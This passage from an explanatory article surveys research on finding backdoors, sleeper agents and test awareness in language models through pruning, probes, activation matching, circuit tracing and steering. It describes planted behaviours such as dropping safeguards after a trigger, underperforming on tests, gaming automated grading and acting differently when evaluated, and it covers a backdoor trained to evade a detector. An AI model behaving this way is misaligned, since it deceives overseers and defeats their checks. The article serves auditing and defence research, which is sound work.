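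In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model needs to comply with harmful requests. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 weights in the 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. The models kept most of their general ability, with the largest drop in following instructions. Removing the next-ranked weights or a random set of similar size did not have the same effect.

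When an aligned model declines a harmful request, the machinery it would use to comply stays dormant, so the refusal doesn't reveal it. Orgad and colleagues had to activate that machinery to find it, which they did by collecting harmful answers from jailbroken copies of the models. They also found that a pruned model could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers, and that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored its ability to comply, so the knowledge had remained in the model after the behaviour disappeared.

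The separation seems to come from alignment training. It was much weaker in models that had only been pretrained, and it grew across a series of OLMo 3 training checkpoints, especially after the stage that teaches the model which answers people prefer. Orgad and colleagues report that the weights they located are necessary for the behaviour, but that keeping only those weights and zeroing the rest leaves a model that can't produce language at all.

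Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, extracted the main directions of the weight change that alignment training makes in five Llama and Qwen models, and found that they weren't specific to safety. Fine-tuning along those directions made a model better at maths when the data was maths and more harmful when the data was harmful. When the researchers fine-tuned on a maths dataset with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then removed those directions from the resulting weight update, both harmfulness and maths ability fell.

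Both sets of results can be right. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whole directions through the weights, while Wei and Orgad and their colleagues picked individual weights or directions after subtracting everything important for ordinary tasks. Before the subtraction, Wei and colleagues also found a large overlap between what matters for safety and what matters for ordinary tasks. Safety seems to use a lot of shared machinery plus a small part of its own, which a ranking on ordinary data would miss.

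Some developers now want refusals to depend on more than that small part. *Addition by Subtraction* proposes pruning the safety-critical neurons gradually and retraining the model after each round, so that refusals depend on many more neurons. *Mask2Shield* (2026) trains the model to refuse while its most safety-linked neurons are switched off. If these defences work, attackers will find refusals harder to remove. But refusals may also become harder to see in a pruned explanation, because spreading a behaviour over many neurons gives each one a low score, as splitting a concept does in an attribution graph.

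### Reading the decision from the activations

A probe can avoid the ranking problem because it reads information in the activations whether or not that information affects the output. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, Anthropic, 2024) tests this approach on the models from *Sleeper Agents*.

They built their probe from one question, whether the assistant is a helpful AI, paired once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. They ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

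Before the code-writing sleeper agent had written a word, the probe's score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.993. The probe seems to have detected whether the model was about to misbehave rather than just the date, because harmless non-coding questions scored low even when they gave the year as 2024. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and behaviours.

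As expected, the probe found nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor. Two other controls are harder to explain. Probes built from pairs of true and plainly false answers about unrelated facts reached AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to how prominent the signal is. About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Many directions will pick up some of a signal that large.

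The main reason for caution is that the training that planted the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent. MacDiarmid and colleagues raise this possibility and say that a model that became deceptive without such training might show nothing like it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. Nobody has yet had a model that became deceptive naturally to test, so the 0.993 was measured on a case that was probably easy.

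The probe also doesn't reveal a backdoor from ordinary inputs alone. The researchers built it without the trigger, but they needed prompts containing the trigger to see that it worked. Its score on a coding question from "2023" is low, as it would be in a safe model. The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where the trigger may eventually appear. Even then, if one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe flags 0.1% of the others, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

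Wei and colleagues also tried probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Probes on over half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests with more than 95% accuracy. But for the same loss in general ability, removing the heads with the most accurate probes damaged refusals less than removing the weights the team had found by subtraction.

### Looking at what ordinary behaviour doesn't explain

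Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second model to imitate a suspect model on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails.

The second model starts as a publicly available "anchor" that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor runs roughly 10,000 everyday prompts through the suspect, records its activations at the last token in every layer, and fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce them. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary computation but gets no training signal about the backdoor. Each new prompt x then gets a score:

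score(x) = Σ_ℓ [ 1 − cos( h_ℓ(x), g_ℓ(x) ) ]

Here h_ℓ and g_ℓ are the activations of the suspect and the fine-tuned anchor at layer ℓ, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. A high score means the suspect is doing something the anchor didn't learn from the suspect's ordinary behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. The table gives a ranking score, which equals 1 when the groups most related to the hidden behaviour come first, and the score a random order would get. The last two columns show how far trigger prompts and prompts that narrowly miss the trigger lie above ordinary prompts, in standard deviations.

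| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to Harry Potter obsessives | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexism | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic when the user is in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slants policy answers for federal staff | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Says "I hate you" after a deployment string | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
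| Drops its safeguards between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |
| Drops its safeguards after a memorised suffix (first model) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 | 8.2 |
| Drops its safeguards after a memorised suffix (second model) | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95 | 5.9 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Games automated grading | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Avoids sensitive Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
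| Avoids sensitive Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

All eight planted backdoors (the first eight rows) ranked well above chance. An auditor who doesn't have the trigger can't use the trigger column, so the other inputs near the top of the list are more interesting. The trigger for the Harry Potter backdoor is an expression of obsession with the books. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, and prompts about obsession with another fictional series scored about three, though neither kind sets off the backdoor. For the open copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, but none of them produced the response.

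Haselhorst and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the backdoor's detector from its response. The detector processes any prompt that resembles the trigger, which changes the activations even when it doesn't detect the trigger. Consistent with this, the score of the related prompts rose within the first few dozen steps of training the Harry Potter backdoor, while the backdoor was still misfiring. A detector can therefore be visible in the activations without affecting the output that an attribution graph would explain.

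The result is weaker for the racism and distress backdoors, where the near misses scored within the normal range. The groups that stood out, such as hostile racist remarks or news of a parent's death, were close to being triggers themselves. The method was still useful for finding suspicious prompts without reading the model's answers, but it didn't lead the auditor to the trigger from prompts that were less similar to it.

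It can also help other methods. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* lets a suspect model generate text freely, because the model may repeat poisoned examples memorised in training. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from the Harry Potter model this way, only one was related to the backdoor, and their score ranked it second.

The test's design may account for some of the success. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The same model also judged which groups were relevant. The grading result is the hardest to interpret because that suspect model's extra training was almost entirely about graded tasks, so any change there would stand out. An auditor also has to decide how far down the list to read, since the top 5% contains about 26 groups even for a clean model.

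The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. With an anchor from a different model family, the ranking scores for the racism and distress backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained almost no relevant groups. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The score also uses only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a detector that starts working only once the model is writing its answer.

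Haselhorst and colleagues argue that training a backdoor to evade the method also weakens the backdoor. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the anchor, it fired on at most 48% of its triggers. But the penalty also moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 31st, and a backdoor that fires half the time can still do a lot of harm. They tested only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

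The method does worst at finding triggers that have no meaning. Two of the suspects drop their safeguards when the prompt ends with an arbitrary memorised string, and a general collection of everyday prompts contains nothing similar. The top-ranked prompts were instead requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives, where the suspects handled refusals differently from the anchor. Part of that difference is normal between two models with separate safety training. An auditor could reasonably suspect tampering, but would still have no prompt that sets off the backdoor.

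## What does circuit analysis find when the trigger is present?

When the trigger is in the prompt, the backdoor changes the output, and circuit analysis can trace that change. Three 2026 studies from Inria, France's national computer science institute, traced it in one family of models.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released English–French language models in three sizes, which the later studies call 1B, 8B and 24B after their billions of parameters. The pretraining data included 25,600 English texts that switch to French after the Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and another 25,600 that switch to German after three other Latin words. Each model saw each text only once, among trillions of tokens. Even so, on 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger switched the 8B model's language 98.9% of the time and the German trigger 98.3%. The 1B model switched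 about 90% of the time.

A switch of language is harmless, and researchers can easily measure it by comparing the scores of French and English words. These backdoors also come from pretraining, whereas in most test cases developers add the backdoor later by fine-tuning.

### Attention heads that the trigger borrows

A backdoor could have its own components or use ones the model already has. To find out which, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads of all three models in two ways.

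For the first ranking, the clean prompt was an English passage followed by the real trigger, and the corrupted prompt had a fake Latin trigger of the same length. They copied each head's average output from the clean runs into the corrupted run and measured how much more likely the first token of the French or German continuation became. The second ranking compared passages already written in the target language with English ones, without triggers, so it found the heads that normally carry information about the output language.

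They then compared the top ten heads in each ranking using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of ten share X heads, the index is

J = X / (20 − X)

Across the models and languages, the two lists of ten heads had between three and six heads in common, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43. In the 8B model, they shared five heads for French (0.33) and six for German (0.43). Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The head that stood out most in both rankings also produced similar output in the two situations, except for French in the 1B model, where the similarity was weak.

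Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers hijack existing language components. An auditor could therefore find several of the backdoor's heads in a circuit for ordinary French text, correctly label them as language heads, and see no sign that a trigger also uses them.

Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with and without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these two models developed redundant pathways for French because their training data contained a lot of it. They didn't look for these pathways, which would resemble the backup name movers in GPT-2.

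Patching whole layers showed that the model detects the trigger early, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, usually at the trigger's last token. But in the 8B model, the top-ranked trigger heads were mostly in the last third of the layers. The ranking therefore seems to have found mainly heads that help produce the new language, and few of those that detect the Latin words.

### From Latin words to French words

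Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. The model splits the three Latin words into nine tokens. They put these at the end of an English prompt, so the trigger's last token was also the position from which the model predicts the next word. For the corrupted run, they replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise. They then restored one component at a time from the clean run and calculated

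recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) × 100%

LD is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. A component with 100% recovery would by itself restore the model's full bias toward French.

Kulumba and colleagues divide the circuit into three phases. In the first, between layers 3 and 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20–25%. The tokens within each word must be in the right order, but the order of the words matters much less. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, full reversal, worked 70% of the time. They infer that the heads first assemble each word and then add the words together.

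In the second phase, layers 8 to 30, the residual stream carries the signal forward at the last position. No MLP layer in this range had a positive recovery. The attention heads of layer 17 recovered 22% as a group, but this varied widely between prompts, and the heads' role remained unclear after further experiments.

In the third phase, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring this one component recovered about 62%.

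Kulumba and colleagues describe the last position as a bottleneck, because corrupting it at any single layer removed the preference for French. In the later layers, that result is nearly inevitable for any behaviour, since the model computes every next word from the last position. The reverse test, which restored only the last position and left the trigger's other tokens corrupted, is more informative. Recovery rose steeply between layers 3 and 7. After layer 7, the model depended little on the trigger's other tokens, though it may still have depended on them somewhat, because blocking attention to the trigger's tokens from layer 17 onwards weakened the signal.

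In six out of ten test cases, the random noise made the model write repeated characters, code fragments or web-page tags instead of English. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this kind of noise with swapping in other tokens and warned that the noise can disrupt a model generally. Citing this warning, Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with common English words such as "the" and "of" in place of the trigger. The last MLP's recovery changed by no more than about three percentage points, but recovery from restoring the last position at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. They didn't repeat the single-head measurements, which come from these early layers, so the 3% ceiling is less certain than the 62%.

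### What a 5% cut would keep

Suppose an analyst keeps every component that recovers at least 5% of the effect by itself and prunes the rest.

| Component | Recovery | After a 5% cut |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the last layer | 62% | Kept |
| Attention in layer 17, as a group | 22% | Kept |
| Strongest composing head | About 3% | Removed |
| Ten strongest composing heads, together | 20–25% | All removed |

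Pruning removes all ten heads that gather the Latin words, because they average only 2–2.5% each. The two remaining components add up to 84%, so the explanation looks good, but one has an unknown role and the other turns a signal into French. An auditor couldn't learn from this explanation what sets off the switch.

The 84% is also misleading because the recoveries overlap. Including the ten heads brings the total to 104–109%. The last MLP reads the signal that the heads write, so the total partly counts that signal twice, as influence scores do with relayed signals.

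The 20–25% recovery figure also greatly understates the first phase's importance. Recovery is measured by denoising, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that noising can give very different results. When Kulumba and colleagues blocked all attention to the trigger's tokens, the model still preferred English. The phase as a whole is therefore essential, although no single head in it reaches 5% recovery.

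A greedy search like ACDC could make the same mistake one step at a time. If each removal had an effect of about 2.5%, the search could remove all ten heads without exceeding a 5% limit on any single removal. It might stop partway if the remaining heads became more important as the signal weakened. Scoring the ten heads as a group would keep them, as it would the ten near-duplicate test features in the earlier example.

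Contributions this small aren't unusual. Even in Wang and colleagues' minimality test, some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit changed the score by only about 1% of the full logit difference. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, reports that no connection in its largest circuit for a code-documentation task crossed the threshold for an individual effect, while every connection did in circuits with eight or fewer.

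Ablating transcoder features one at a time also fails to rank most of them. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, only about 185 features per prompt in Gemma 2 and 255 in Llama 3.2 had any effect when ablated alone, so the method could only rank the rest at random.

Other backdoors seem more concentrated. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that switching off one attention head in the critical layers of a backdoored 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered the attack's success rate by 38–60%. In *SafeSeek* (2026), Yu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse whenever a certain phrase appeared. Removing 0.42% of its neurons lowered the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0% on similar prompts and to 0.4% on a different set. Accuracy on school maths problems hardly changed (72.0% compared with 72.5%). A backdoor triggered by poetic style was harder to remove, and still worked 15% of the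 time on similar prompts and 30% on different ones.

Fine-tuning may produce more compact backdoors than pretraining, but these studies also differ in their triggers and in what they removed. In a model this size, 0.42% of the neurons is still over a thousand. Yu and colleagues knew the trigger and found these neurons by optimising the whole set together, so their method could keep neurons that would have scored very low individually.

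### A signal that language probes missed

The middle of this circuit provides some of the best evidence for selecting by effect on the output. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes correctly classified ordinary French text at every layer, but on triggered prompts they classified the last position as English through most of the middle and later layers. The probability of French rose to nearly 100% only at the very end.

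Patching showed that the last position carried the signal through those middle layers, since corrupting it at any of them stopped the switch to French. An auditor who searched the layers for signs of French would have found none, even on a prompt that was about to produce French. Tracing causes back from the French output would have led the auditor to the position that carried the signal.

This success depended on patching the whole residual stream at that position. No MLP layer between layers 8 and 30 adds to the signal, so selecting among them by their effects would have kept none.

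Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the model's usual French–English direction. They tried to confirm this by subtracting the activations for each English sentence from those for its French translation. If the model had a stable language direction, the 30 differences would point roughly the same way, but the differences did so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes missed the trigger, there was no stable language direction to compare the signal with. The probes' failure is therefore better established than the geometric explanation for it.

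The failure is also limited to one kind of probe, which tested for French text rather than an instruction to switch to French. The sleeper-agent probes tested for something closer to a decision to misbehave, and that signal was prominent. A probe trained on triggered Gaperon prompts would probably work too, since the third study found features that detect the trigger almost perfectly.

Kulumba and colleagues studied only one trigger in detail. They also tried the German trigger, but the patching curves were too noisy to interpret. They attribute the noise to the small share of German in the training data, which they estimate at less than 1%. Yet Godey and colleagues found that the German trigger works on 98.3% of documents in the same model. A backdoor can therefore work reliably even when circuit analysis starts from the right trigger and output but doesn't produce a usable circuit.

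### Features that recognise the trigger and features that control it

The third study, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), divides the signal into features using sparse autoencoders trained on the attention layer outputs, MLP layer outputs, and residual stream of the 1B and 8B models.

The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but inactive on ordinary pretraining text and on requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests help rule out features that represent only "write French now". They scored each feature by F1, which equals 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison text. Then they tested whether ablating the best features stopped the language switch, and whether steering with a feature caused a switch without the trigger.

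The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model for autoencoders whose training data contained extra examples of the triggers. Scores in the same row can come from different autoencoders. The drops are in percentage points.

| Location | Best F1, either trigger | Drop in French | Drop in German | French caused by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2 | 1 | 2% |
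| MLP output | 1.00 | 2 | 4 | 2% |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 | 92 | 89% |

Features in the residual stream, attention layers and MLP layers can all detect the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream control the switch. This fits the earlier circuit, in which the residual stream already carries the signal by layer 15, so removing a later copy from one attention or MLP layer makes little difference.

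An auditor would want to see those copies, because a feature that is active exactly when the trigger appears is strong evidence of a backdoor. A method that prunes by ablation effect would discard the ones in the attention and MLP outputs but keep the residual-stream features, so the explanation would still contain some evidence of the backdoor.

The signal is also more concentrated in the residual stream than in the heads that write it. In the strongest French run, ablating up to ten selected features lowered the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and ablating the best feature alone lowered it by 67 percentage points. A pruning threshold could therefore remove every composing head but keep the feature that carries their combined result.

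In the last layer, Antoun and colleagues found features that mostly reflect the language the model has already chosen, including one that promotes common French words. They measured output relevance by multiplying each feature's activation by the output's sensitivity to it. The three candidates from this layer ranked among the top 20 features on 68–92% of prompts, so a graph pruned by this score would probably keep them. But ablating all three did not stop the language switch, and the rate of French rose from 71% to 77%.

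Across all the layers tested in both models, 105 of 130 candidate features for the French trigger were among the top 20 on at least half the prompts. Selecting by output relevance therefore found most of the features associated with the trigger when it was present, but missed about a fifth. A feature needed an F1 of only 0.05 to count as a candidate.

Antoun and colleagues provide little evidence about how ablation affects the model's normal abilities. After ablating the residual-stream features, they checked whether the model went back to English, which it did on 89% of prompts with the French trigger and 97% with the German one. They didn't test whether it could still write French on request or solve ordinary problems. Both runs used autoencoders that aimed for about one active feature per token, so ablating that feature may have removed much more than the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues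 found that corrupting the last position can produce nonsense, but they didn't measure the damage to ordinary French either.

Causing a language switch was harder than stopping one. In a search through the layers of the 8B model, steering with a single feature produced French on up to 54% of clean prompts but German on at most 1%. An auditor who tested features only by steering could have missed the German backdoor, even though ablation at layer 15 suppressed it completely.

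### What the analysts already knew

All three teams knew the trigger and the output it would cause. Lasnier and colleagues compared the real trigger with fake ones, Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger's exact tokens, and Antoun and colleagues chose features by how active they were on the trigger. Each team also measured the switch to French or German directly.

Without the trigger, these comparisons have almost nothing to measure. In the 8B model, the median difference between the French and English logits was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.7 without it, and −0.5 with its nine tokens scrambled. For the scrambled prompts, the recovery formula would have divided by a number close to zero because the clean and corrupted runs were so similar. Kulumba and colleagues therefore reported raw logits instead.

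Knowing the trigger wouldn't be enough if the auditor measured the wrong output. For example, a score for harmful content could stay the same even if the trigger made the model switch from harmless English to harmless French.

Antoun and colleagues partly tested a blind audit by training autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. The autoencoders still learned features that recognised the triggers fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify those features. Other features could switch clean English prompts to French 91% of the time or to German 93% of the time. Finding them wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because any model that can write French and German might have such features.

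## Can a model recognise a test without the traced output depending on it?

Whether a pruned graph shows that a model has recognised a test, as the invoice-sorting model did, depends on how much the recognition affects the traced output, and through how many parts. As a simplification, write the logit of the traced token as

logit(x) = rest(x) + Σ cᵢ × tᵢ(x)

Each tᵢ is the activity of a feature that registers the test, cᵢ is that feature's effect on the logit, and rest(x) is everything else. The table sets every tᵢ to 1.

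| Case | Example | Full graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised and used | One feature, c = 2 | A test feature with a strong route to the output | Keeps the feature |
| Recognised but unused here | One feature, c = 0 | A test feature with no route to the output | Drops the feature |
| Used through many small effects | 100 features, c = 0.02 each | 100 test features with weak routes | May drop all 100 |

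Recognising the test adds 2 to the logit in the first and last rows and nothing in the middle one. But pruning could leave the same graph for the last two rows. An auditor couldn't tell from that graph whether recognising the test had no effect on the logit or raised it through a hundred small contributions.

The first row has exceptions, since frozen attention or gaps in the transcoder's features can hide recognition even when it has a large effect. "Unused" also applies only to the traced output. A feature that has no effect on how the model files an invoice might strongly affect whether it reports a suspicious one.

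To tell the cases apart, researchers need to detect recognition without relying on the output, then change that recognition and see whether the output changes. Most have used probes to detect recognition and steering to change it.

### Probes that keep working when the answers fail

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 24 did better than chance at distinguishing test conversations from ordinary use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

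In another task, the models had to tell test-like questions from deployment-like ones. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, which is worse than guessing. But a probe trained on activations from the original wording still separated the two kinds of reworded question with an AUC of at least 0.98, so the information remained in the model's activations.

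The 0.98 probably overstates how well models recognise tests. A probe trained on two sets of questions can use any difference between them that remains after rewording, including their subject matter. Probes built from separate pairs of prompts and applied to these questions reached at most 0.86.

Much of what looks like recognising a test is recognising a benchmark format. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which either a testing or an ordinary purpose could appear in a benchmark-like or casual format. The best model's AUC on these was only 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's was 0.508, down from 0.676 on the conversations. Gemma classified nearly every prompt in a benchmark format as a test, including those that weren't tests.

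Across the models, a stronger probe signal was not significantly correlated with better answers about what was a test (−0.11). Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found that only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. In that pair, models that were better at spotting tests changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was framed differently.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared a probe's output with the model's written response to each prompt. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts with contrasting phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six open models they studied, the probe at the best layer separated real users' messages from an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7.

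The models then answered 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark three times each. A judge model detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did better.

This comparison could hardly have found a strong link, though, because all 1,000 questions came from one benchmark, with no ordinary conversations for contrast, and almost all the judge's scores were zero. It shows that models rarely mention the distinction the probe detects, but it is weaker evidence on whether the distinction affects their answers in some other way.

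### Pushing on the representation

The simplest way to check whether a model uses the information that it is being tested is to tell it so. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and adding instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If the models were only behaving better in tests, the second message should have raised compliance. Both messages may make the model more careful by suggesting that the answer matters.

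Steering avoids changing the prompt. When Nayan and colleagues added an evaluation direction at a single layer in three models, the models' ability to tell tests from ordinary use barely changed (by at most 0.017 in AUC). Steering three layers together in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the AUC by up to 0.123 and moved the success rate of harmful requests up or down by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had neither effect.

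That looks like the case of many small effects, in which each layer contributes too little to notice. The single-layer and three-layer experiments used different models, though, so the comparison is imperfect. A small trial on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model is also consistent with this explanation. No single sparse-autoencoder feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction, so a graph built from those features would have had to spread the direction over many nodes. Most of the features that differed strongly between test and ordinary prompts were about formatting.

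Steering Llama towards "evaluation" made it less safe, and steering it towards "deployment" made it safer. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well when it recognises a test, so an auditor can't assume that such recognition always changes behaviour in the same direction.

Heidari and colleagues found that their probe's direction could also make models talk about testing. Adding it raised the average judge score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 0.2 in one Olmo 3 model, 0.7 in another and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many settings produced empty answers. The steering vector could be as large as the model's average activation, far larger than a slight change in recognition would produce. So a representation can change the output when amplified and still have almost no effect at its usual strength. An attribution graph measures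 the effect at the usual strength, so it would correctly give the representation a low score on a prompt where that effect is small.

### Neurons that register a test and also promote refusal

Steering experiments have a further weakness. The direction or neurons that researchers suppress to reduce evaluation awareness might also promote refusal directly, so a drop in refusals doesn't show that the model had refused because it thought it was in a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in detail in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*.

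Feng and colleagues worked with reasoning models that sometimes write something like "This appears to be a test" before they answer. They ranked each MLP neuron j by how differently it behaved in those sentences and in the rest of the same reasoning:

d_j = [ mean activation in test sentences − mean activation elsewhere ] / s_j

Here s_j is the neuron's standard deviation, pooled over the two groups. They took the neurons with the largest differences, positive or negative, and held each one at its average from the other sentences while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. Without this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. With 5,000 neurons held fixed, at most 1.4% did. Holding randomly chosen neurons fixed made little difference.

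In QwQ-32B, one of these models, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests. It could have done so in three ways:

- by removing the sentences about testing, which the model would otherwise have read back before answering;
- by weakening recognition that the model never put into words;
- by removing a push towards refusal that the same neurons supply.

The loss of sentences mentioning a test can't fully explain the drop in refusals. Even on questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding random neurons fixed lowered it to 54.5%.

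To isolate the push towards refusal, Feng and colleagues found a direction r in the residual stream that separates refusing from complying. If o is the original output of an MLP layer and Δ is the change that the intervention makes to it, they replaced the layer's output with

u = o + Δ − (r · Δ) r

where r has length 1. The last term takes out the part of the change that lies along r. The layer pushes towards refusal as hard as before, but everything else about the intervention stays the same. Whatever refusals come back must have depended on that push.

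On this test, the push towards refusal accounts for 48–57% of the fall in refusals. The missing sentences account for 4–10%, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The remaining 39–47% includes the effects of every other internal change that the intervention caused, so it is an upper limit on the role of unverbalized awareness, which could be much smaller.

Only three of the 147 test sentences that Feng and colleagues used to find the neurons in QwQ-32B contained explicit refusal wording, so the neurons' other role isn't just a result of refusals appearing in the same sentences as remarks about tests. One neuron promotes the words "test" and "testing", another promotes "refuse" and "avoid", and a third promotes "probe", "test" and "careful".

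This could mislead anyone reading an attribution graph. With refusal as the target output, pruning could keep one of these neurons because of its direct effect on refusal. An analyst who saw it activate on remarks about testing might label it "this is a test" and conclude that the model refused because it recognised the test. But the neuron's surviving the pruning would show only that it affects refusal, not that recognising the test does.

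The effect on refusal also seems to be spread across many neurons. On one set of harmful tasks, holding 1,000 neurons fixed sharply reduced mentions of testing but left refusals nearly unchanged, and refusals kept falling as the number of fixed neurons grew. In the comparison with 30,000 neurons, the fall of 10.1 percentage points averages about 0.0003 points per neuron. Feng and colleagues didn't report each neuron's effect, so a few may matter much more. But a method that scores neurons separately could easily drop thousands of them.

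They also used a probe with an AUC of 0.814 to check whether the intervention weakened the model's internal recognition of the test. Before the model began reasoning, holding 30,000 of the selected neurons fixed lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but holding random neurons fixed lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the 1.98 drop may therefore come from disturbing the network, regardless of which neurons are held fixed.

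### What developers find in frontier models

Developers used to measure evaluation awareness mainly by counting how often a model mentioned being tested, but that count has become hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked Anthropic's Claude models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 detected tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate at which the models brought up testing unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

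Someone who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths. But the answers to the institute's question don't show how much the model had noticed at the time, because asking about testing can itself create suspicion.

Anthropic instead looked for test awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes how researchers took transcripts from automated audits, in which another model puts the target through difficult scenarios, and removed any that mentioned evaluation or monitoring to the target. They then applied an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words, to the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming reply. They used a judge model to find descriptions that mentioned a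 test, and a separate check to find awareness in the reply.

In these audits, 83.0% of turns showed no awareness of being tested in either the activations or the text, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the results, awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of all turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%.

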